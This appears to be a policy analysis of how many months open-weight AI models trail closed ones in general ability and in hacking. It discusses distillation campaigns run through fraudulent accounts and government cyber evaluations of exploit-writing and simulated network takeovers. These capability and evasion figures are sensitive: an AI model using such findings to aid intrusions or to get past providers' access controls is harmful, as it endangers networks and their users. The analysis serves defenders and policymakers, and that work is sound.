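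They divide the history into three periods: early scaling, when developers mostly made models bigger; reasoning, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024; and agents, which began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Each period has its own tests, from school mathematics in the first to software engineering and web research in the third. Each model's result on a test is scored relative to the best result, which counts as 100, and its combined score is the average of these relative scores.

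On this view the gap moves in cycles, widening when a closed lab makes an advance and narrowing as other labs work out how it was done and catch up. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues say the catch-up time has halved with each period.

There are good reasons to doubt the halving, which rests on only three periods. The length of the second depends on which model counts as having caught up. Cloutier and colleagues scored R1 12.1 points below the first reasoning model and counted the gap as closed only when DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025. Raschka and the WeirdML team both count the original R1 as matching a closed model after 4.3 months. With 4.3 months for the second period and 4.8 for the third, the catch-up time didn't halve and, if anything, grew. The length of the third period also depends on which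 closed model it starts from. Open-weight models took six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

Catching the first model of a period is also easier than catching the leader. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 120 days on average in the second period and every 51 days in the third. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on their score, it was still six ECI points behind GPT-5.4 Pro.

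I think their account of cycles is more useful than the halving. If the lag grows with each big advance and then shrinks, the slope of a trend line depends on where in the cycle it starts. A line that starts when the lag is longest will almost always point down.

### A forecast of no lag by 3 December

A chart shared on Twitter in June 2026 showed that the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. In a partly joking post, Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, fitted a line to the data and extended it until the lag reached zero, around 3 December 2026.

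Dborin then repeated the exercise on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes. The average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months, over the whole period. Most of the improvement came from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other measures, it grew moderately. His own analysis therefore already gave a good reason to doubt the forecast in his title.

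Raschka calculated that the lag was 93 days on 3 December. He used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate, so his figure isn't an exact test of a line drawn on the Intelligence Index. But the difference between the indexes is unlikely to explain a three-month miss. Even when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, it was 64 days behind.

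The line had several problems. The scores come from applying the index's 2026 tests to every older model, and yaroslavvb warns that the earliest models score so low on them that their order is noisy. In yaroslavvb's version of the chart, the lag peaks at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks later, and Raschka puts R1 only 4.3 months behind. The two figures come from different indexes, but they suggest that much of the decline was a single drop at the start of 2025. A straight line fitted to a drop like that shows a steady decline and projects it forward.

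The forecast date also depends on which points the line goes through. A line from V3's 9.8 months to GLM-5.2's 3.4 months reaches zero around the end of March 2027. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest lag on the chart, 2.2 months in April 2026, so a line from it to GLM-5.2 in June goes up and never reaches zero. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a June 2026 forum post, has the same kind of chart drawn with ECI scores, without the sudden collapse at the end, although a commenter pointed out that Epoch AI's own analysis was close to Artificial Analysis's.

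In Mozilla's fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the 4.4-month lag would disappear in about 11 months, around the end of July 2027. I think trusting that date would be the same mistake as trusting 3 December.

A rule that relied on such a line would have gone badly wrong. In June, a regulator who trusted Dborin's trend line would have expected downloadable models to catch up with closed ones by December, and might have given up on using the lag to prepare. A regulator who trusted the flat average would have planned on nearly five months, but Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model after 64 days. The second mistake is probably worse, since software vendors would still have been fixing their products when the weights came out. It would be safer to plan for the shortest recently measured lags and to measure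 again after each major release.

### American and Chinese open-weight models

The lag mostly reflects what Chinese developers release. When the WeirdML team excluded non-Chinese open-weight models, its lag estimates barely changed for any date back to July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before then, the Chinese-only lag was notably longer. American companies have kept releasing weights, but their models have often been weaker. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 140.8 on the ECI, while a model Alibaba released less than two weeks earlier scores 145.8.

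On 3 December 2026, the leading American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which had matched Claude Fable 5 and was 177 days behind. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched the newer Fable 5.1 and was 93 days behind. The difference is 84 days, or about three months, as Raschka reports.

That figure compares the ages of the closed models that each one matched. It doesn't mean that Ergo arrived three months after an equally good Chinese model. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 27 days before Ergo and had a higher score, so the delay was at least 27 days, and longer if an earlier Chinese model had also reached Ergo's level.

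If Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights before Kimi K3.1 Pro and no one else had released comparable models, the lag on 3 December could have been up to 177 days instead of 93. If American developers had stopped, it would still have been 93 days, so an American law against releasing weights would not have changed the measured lag that day. A change of policy in Beijing might have nearly doubled it.

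### Three to six months, with no clear trend

For general ability on public tests, I think three to six months is a defensible range for 2026. It includes both of Epoch AI's figures, Dborin's average, Mozilla's fit and the 93 days that Raschka measured in December. CAISI's six months for GLM-5.2 is at the top of the range. The lag can be shorter on the day a strong model comes out, about two months. It may be much longer for work that doesn't resemble a public test. The best available guide for that work is the 8 to 10 months from the private benchmarks.

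All of these figures count from the day the public could use the closed model. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training the model behind Fable 5 in mid-February 2026, the company waited about 114 days to release it. Ergo matched Fable 5 175 days after release, so it would be about 289 days behind counting from the end of training. The developer, and anyone it gave early access to, had those extra months to prepare.

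Nobody has established a trend since early 2025. The WeirdML team found a growing lag, Dborin's average was flat, and Cloutier and colleagues saw models catching up faster. Raschka used one method from May 2024 to December 2026, and the lags he lists for the leading models are 71, 130, 95 and 64 days. They could be the start of a decline since R1, but two points after a peak are weak evidence. Epoch AI's estimate moves by two months when it changes the rule for what counts as catching up, more than the estimate moved between October 2025 and May 2026. To show a real change of a month or two, someone would have to keep the same method through several more rounds of releases.

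## Why do capabilities spread, and how soon do they become cheap?

The companies that release the best open-weight models have far less computing power than the leading companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the best open-weight models are only months behind. Followers can keep up because training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year.

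### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what falling costs do to the order in which companies reach a capability. In their model, money buys computation and an algorithm turns the computation into performance:

performance = A(H(i))

Here, i is the money a developer invests in training, H converts dollars into operations, and A converts operations into performance. Better chips improve H and better algorithms improve A, so the same investment yields more performance every year.

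Suppose the combined gain is sixfold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $17 million next year and under $3 million the year after. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, since more and more people can afford a given level of capability. A company that keeps spending $100 million would get a model next year that would cost $600 million today, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spender therefore reaches a new ability first, and by the time smaller companies reach it, the biggest spender has a more capable model.

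The lead can shrink where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve while everyone else caught up. Pilz and colleagues worry about dangerous abilities with a similar performance ceiling, because defenders could no longer count on having a better model than the attacker.

Since 2023, events have mostly matched the model. Closed developers have reached new levels first, as OpenAI did with reasoning models, and the score gap has stayed at seven or eight ECI points while both sides improved. Pilz and colleagues also expected the leaders to pull further ahead by raising their spending faster than everyone else, but that hasn't clearly happened. Ho finds the gap in training computation has grown somewhat, yet the lag in capability looks roughly constant.

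The basic model also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in the paper, when they discuss released weights, which turned out to matter a great deal. DeepSeek paid to train R1, and everyone else could download it the day it was released, without waiting until training a similar model cost a few thousand dollars.

So a capability becomes downloadable only when a company that has matched it decides to release its model, and companies change their minds. Baidu gave up its closed policy after DeepSeek released R1, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning a closed one, with open versions to follow eventually.

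### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Most of the fall in training costs comes from algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast they improve, using the capability scores behind the ECI and this formula:

C = k × log(F) + b

In the equation C = k log(F) + b, C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, and b represents the quality of the training recipe. The slope k sets how much capability extra computation adds. Ho and colleagues measured k on three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a recipe and differ in how much computation went into them, and found an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, log(F) can fall by 0.297/0.168 a year while capability stays the same, so the computation needed shrinks by a factor of about six every year.

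The sixfold figure is rough. The Llama 2 models alone would give a fourfold gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that new techniques and better data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. Chips improve more slowly. Pilz and colleagues report that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is growth of about 1.4 times a year.

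These rates give a rough idea of how long followers would lag if efficiency were the only way to catch up. A company with a tenth of the leader's computation has to wait until algorithms are ten times as efficient, which takes 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year. If both companies also make their training runs four times larger every year, as the largest developers did in the 2010s, the wait is about nine months, or eleven if efficiency improves threefold a year. Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 was four months, so either algorithms improve faster than these estimates or followers have help that leaders don't.

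No rule could stop algorithms from improving, and as they improve, models that fall below a legal threshold set at a fixed number of operations become more capable each year. Governments can, however, limit who gets chips. American export controls already hold back Chinese developers, though Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. Ho doubts that the computing gap will narrow in the next two or three years, since leading American companies will soon have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each. By the arithmetic above, doubling the gap from tenfold to twentyfold would delay the spread of capabilities by about another three to five months, which is a lot compared with today's lag but would not stop the spread.

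### Published methods and moving staff

A company can save years of research by learning what worked elsewhere. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that research advances now spread mainly through employees who change companies.

Knowing that a capability is possible also helps others reproduce it. After Google DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team used a few high-level details to build a similar system within seven months. Its version scored 80% on a measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less computation. Ho has heard second-hand that Anthropic built one in about two weeks.

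Ho still doubts that copied ideas make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. Even a follower who knows exactly how a model was made on the day it comes out needs perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything.

Ideas also flow from poorer companies to richer ones. DeepSeek described the techniques that let it train V3 with a tenth of the computation Meta used for Llama 3, and richer companies read the same papers. They can also hire the researchers, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

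This mechanism keeps the lag from growing into years, but it probably doesn't explain why the lag is as short as four months. A rule against disclosing methods would have little effect, because the leading companies have already stopped publishing most of theirs, and a product launch shows that a method works even if the company doesn't explain it.

### Distillation

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a stronger teacher model assigns to every possible next word. Closed services don't reveal these probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, so a rival can only collect finished answers and train its model to produce similar ones. Training on these answers helps the follower much more than the leader, because the follower benefits from the leader's spending.

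Ho's April 2026 analysis is the most careful attempt to work out how much it helps. His best evidence is indirect:

- DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, this saved several times the usual training computation, and on a mathematics test it saved a hundred times or more. Ho finds it suspicious that the savings differ so much between tests.
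- Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data. Other techniques contributed too, so six is an upper bound for distillation.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and they are only slightly worse on many tests.

From this, Ho tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computation needed several-fold and narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. A company needs only a small number of answers to distil a model. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) to distil R1, and Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

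That estimate uses figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000. At Ho's figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, that is 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it took to distil R1. Some requests were for something other than answers to copy. DeepSeek, for instance, had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades in its own training.

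OpenAI had already told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, as Just Security reports. In June, Anthropic attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges to people linked to Alibaba, bringing the total it had reported to at least 44.8 million, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and counted 151 million exchanges in a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

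The strongest claim comes from a joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). It describes distillation as the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. The agencies infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but that evidence only shows that the companies wanted the data, not how much it improved their models.

Some of the agencies' claims also fit poorly with the models' release dates. The agencies list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before either model was public, so they can only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for about five weeks when K3 came out, which is long enough to refine a model but probably too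 short to train one from scratch.

The timing fits what developers describe. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a staff member at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, says that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point and that the big improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks that a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever worked. Ho agrees that a follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

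**Nobody has shown how many months of the lag, if any, distillation accounts for.** SCSP, an American think tank that wants the practice stopped, concedes that benchmark data can't separate its effect from China's own progress. Anthropic says the Chinese gains depend on distillation "in significant part", but it competes with Chinese developers, has long supported export controls, and gives no estimate of the effect.

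If "several-fold" in Ho's guess means threefold, distillation would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to a 3.3-fold one and shorten the nine-month wait calculated earlier to roughly four and a half months. That is close to the measured lag, so the guess is at least plausible. But somewhat faster algorithmic improvement would fit the measured lag equally well without distillation.

The White House, however, said in an April 2026 memorandum that models distilled without permission match the originals on selected benchmarks but not in full performance. If so, distillation shortens the measured lag more than the real one, which would fit the longer lags on private tests. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the memorandum's claim was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and gives the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a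 counterexample.

Rules could limit distillation more easily than the spread of ideas, because the data has to pass through the closed developer's service. Governments could require companies to check customers' identities or to share information about suspicious accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. A developer could also sell its best model only to selected customers, but it would lose considerable revenue.

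Enforcement is difficult because laboratories can reach the service through resellers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that were banned. Even successful enforcement might only raise the followers' costs. The Zyphra staff member thinks Chinese experts could write training data of the same quality, and that developers distil because it is much cheaper and less trouble than hiring people. A complete block would probably lengthen the lag, but the size of the effect depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation, which nobody has measured.

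### Stolen weights and scattered computers

Stealing a model would eliminate the lag for the thief. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and terrorist groups as possible thieves, who would get the model without paying to train it. The usual estimates of the lag would not reflect a theft unless the thief published the weights. A security rule can target the company that trained the model, because it holds the weights and can protect them.

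Training a model across many sites would let people pool computers that are individually too small, but it wouldn't reduce the computation the model needs. Pilz and colleagues note that bottlenecks between machines waste part of their capacity even within one data centre, and links between distant sites are slower. Every open-weight model that has come near the frontier was made by a single company, so pooled training doesn't explain today's lag. It could still complicate a law that requires whoever trains a model to count the operations, because with many owners it would be unclear who has to count.

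### How soon the frontier fits on a home computer

Anyone who downloads a model the size of GLM-5.2 still has to own or rent a server to run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one top-of-the-range gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

The scores behind that estimate show both of Pilz and colleagues' effects. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond and 52 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. Less than eight months later, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 31 billion parameters scored 71% and 53 on the same two measures, so anyone with the right graphics card could get roughly o1's performance at home. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 85% and 69.

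Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. As of late November 2026, it hadn't published a newer estimate for home computers. Its four-month figure for 2026 covers open-weight models of any size, so it doesn't update that estimate.

Epoch AI concluded that frontier abilities would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If this still holds, the consequences for regulation are large, because a government can watch the companies that rent out servers but has little hope of watching everyone who owns a gaming computer.

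### The falling price of a fixed capability

People who don't run a model themselves pay for each token, and those prices have dropped too. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, so the total bill can rise even when the price per token falls.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price. They then estimated how that cost changed over time for models with the same score. Between April 2024 and late 2025, it fell by a factor of five to ten each year among the models that offered the best value on science and mathematics questions. For software tasks, they had too little data to rule out no change.

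The price fell fastest for the strongest models, by about 31 times a year in the highest-scoring group on GPQA Diamond, compared with 1.7 times in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can sell access to these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. After subtracting the effect of cheaper chips, they estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running models about threefold a year. The sixfold estimate is for the cost of training them.

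The newest abilities haven't become cheap in the same way. Over the same period, the cost of running a benchmark on current models stayed flat or rose, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. Running one software benchmark can cost thousands of dollars, and Epoch AI put the cost of having GLM-5.3 write a working attack on the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000. So price can limit misuse for a while after a capability appears, even when anyone can buy access, but this protection weakens each year as that capability gets cheaper.

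### Small models from closed developers

A capability can become cheap without anyone publishing weights. Closed developers routinely distil their largest models into smaller ones and sell those for less. For example, people who compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time. The small models do worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the one it was distilled from kept the same broad range of abilities.

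These models run on the developer's servers, so the safeguards apply to them as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which spies, criminals and others used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of distillation, involved the more capable Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could cut these users off, but its control was far from perfect. One group used a stolen access key for about three weeks, and the report can include only the operations that Anthropic noticed.

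Small closed models also make distillation cheaper. The American agencies list GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 among the models that Chinese developers copied from. Anthropic says models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the developer then publishes the weights, as Chinese companies often do, the ability spreads to people neither company can monitor.

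## Do dangerous capabilities spread as fast as general ones?

Someone who defends a hospital's computer network needs to know when an attacker will be able to download a model that can break into a network like the hospital's. Knowing that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months in general ability is of little help, because that figure combines mathematics, science questions, coding and much else.

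The average lag could be too long or too short for dangerous capabilities. Dborin found that the lag in coding had shrunk sharply while most other lags grew. Hacking draws heavily on programming skill, so it might spread unusually fast. But closed developers block requests for help with attacks, and some developers of open-weight models remove hacking material from their training data, which might slow its spread.

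Company safety policies already treat each danger separately. Zhang notes that nearly all the published ones set triggers for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A rule based on the lag would also need a separate figure for each danger, and several groups produced one for hacking in 2026.

### Seventy tasks and a simulated company network

Since 2023, AISI has tested how well models can hack, but it first published an estimate of the lag in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

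The study included 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen are within reach of someone with a technical background who knows little about security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

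At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hacking models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The result for the hardest level is the least certain because that level has only eight tasks, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

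The rest of the study tested whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's experts built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded how far it got on average.

On this network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when new.

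AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trail by four to seven months. V4-Pro's run on the network doesn't really fit that range. V4-Pro lost to a seven-month-old model that wasn't the best of its time, so it must be more than seven months behind the frontier. The range fairly describes the best open-weight model, which is the one that matters for the lag.

AISI put the lag at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it seems to have shortened. But the older figure comes from internal tests, and outsiders can't easily check how much of the drop is real.

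The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared prices on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model it matched | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
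| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

An attacker could make about 70 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra runs help less if the model gets stuck at the same place each time. AISI rented the open-weight models from other companies, so it may not have paid the list prices used here.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it is bad at following a long plan. If the problem is long plans, a later model could get further without learning anything new about hacking.

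The simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones because they have no active defenders or intrusion-detection software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Refusals hardly affected the results. V4-Pro declined some tasks, but not consistently enough to stop the tests.

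### Kimi K3, one month later

Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and was better at hacking. In a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of the hacking test "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one run, which the average doesn't show. Four closed models on public sale had already done that, and the best two finished in six and seven of their ten runs. If one success is enough, downloadable models acquired the capability in July 2026, but if the attack has to work most of the time, Kimi K3 didn't have it.

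UK AISI / CAISI also ran ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model has to write code that exploits each flaw, and it earns partial credit for intermediate results. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious result, running any code they choose on the target, on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 didn't achieve it on any.

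The two institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the results compare what the models can do. With the safeguards on, paying customers get less help from the closed models. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, partly because Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench.

### Epoch's hacking index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) introduced a hacking version of the ECI, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them measure how well a model writes exploits. In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry used the index to place the best open-weight model, which by then was GLM-5.3:

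| Model | Access | Released in 2026 | Hacking index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, partners only | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between the closed models of March and April, so Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months but warned that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

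The lag of six to seven months seems longer than the four-month lag in general ability, but the two figures measure different things. The first is GLM-5.3's lag in mid-October, about two months after its release. At release, it was only four to five months behind Mythos Preview. The general figure is a daily average, which also includes the days just after a strong release.

Epoch AI's estimate and AISI's partly use the same data, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Epoch AI's index of about fifteen benchmarks includes AISI's short tasks and simulated networks.

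### The December update

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. A month later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network.

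Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 148 days behind, just under five months. The match is approximate, and Anthropic rated Mythos 5 only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which its partners had received on 7 April. Counting from that date makes the lag almost seven months. Both lags are within the range from July, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

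For three open-weight models there are now estimates of the lag at release for both general ability and hacking:

| Open-weight model | Lag in general ability | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 on the network (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb), about 6 (CAISI) | 4 months on short tasks, just under 7 on the network (AISI); about 4 (CAISI) |
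| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days, or about 2 months (Raschka) | Just under 5 months (AISI's match with Mythos 5) |

Hacking ability probably spreads somewhat more slowly than general ability. V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro lag about three months more in hacking than in general ability, which is a lot when the whole lag is so short. GLM-5.2 is a less clear case, since the American test found that it lagged less in hacking than in general ability.

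Some of the difference may come from the tests rather than the capabilities. AISI builds its own tasks and networks, and the WeirdML team found longer lags on private tests than on public ones, though none of those tests covered hacking. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give the same models a private test of ordinary programming and see whether the lag was just as long.

The Decoder, a news site, suggested another reason after the Kimi K3 results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a rival that trains on Claude's answers collects few examples of that kind. Kimi K3 could then match Western models on ordinary benchmarks without picking up their deeper hacking skills. This fits Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41. But if it's right, the effect didn't last long. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three months later, built from the same base model, and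 its improvement came from what Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as much more additional training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Even a lag for hacking covers at least two abilities, finding a flaw in software and then writing an exploit for it. The evidence on how far each has spread is very different.

Mythos Preview stood out at writing exploits. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The hacking index also mostly measures this ability, so the lag of six to seven months is mainly a lag in writing exploits.

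The ability to find flaws may already have spread much further. Aisle, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already reviewed it with several other AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

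There is evidence on the other side. Across 21 large organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to Anthropic's partners. Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding.

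Epoch AI couldn't settle the question because, as of June, every benchmark for finding flaws in source code was too easy for the best models. Without a harder one, nobody can say how long this ability takes to reach open-weight models, or whether there's any lag left. This matters to software vendors because, if attackers can already find flaws with a downloadable model, the time vendors have left to fix them depends on how soon attackers can exploit them.

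### A steady lag and a rising level

AISI's December finding that the lag was about as long as in July is less reassuring than it may sound. If the lag stays at five months, open-weight models will match any improvement in closed models five months later.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could finish by themselves had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

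If the lag stays at five months and the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed model can always handle tasks about twice as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(5/4.7) ≈ 2.1). In a year, the length that the best open-weight model can handle grows almost sixfold (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). If the best downloadable model could complete a two-hour task this December, the best one next December could complete a task of nearly twelve hours, with the lag still at five months.

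How much the gap between closed and downloadable models matters depends on the defender. A defender who uses the best closed model keeps a twofold advantage over an attacker using a downloaded one. That advantage doesn't help an organisation that hasn't updated its systems in years, because the attacker's model only has to be good enough to breach them, and each year more targets fall within reach.

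Open-weight models improved quickly in 2026. In June, the best one stalled about a third of the way through AISI's older network. In July, another finished it in one of ten attempts. By November, a third open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on better-protected networks. Open-weight models took about seven months to repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

Knowing that the lag is steady is most useful after a sudden jump like that. In April, anyone who expected a lag of four to seven months would have expected open-weight models to reach roughly Mythos Preview's hacking ability between August and November. The finding that the lag "broadly held" doesn't include what ability to expect or when, so a public body that reports the lag ought to also publish the level that open-weight models have reached.

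### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking data from its training text and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding material, according to the news report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

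The company also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results, all of which come from Moonshot:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
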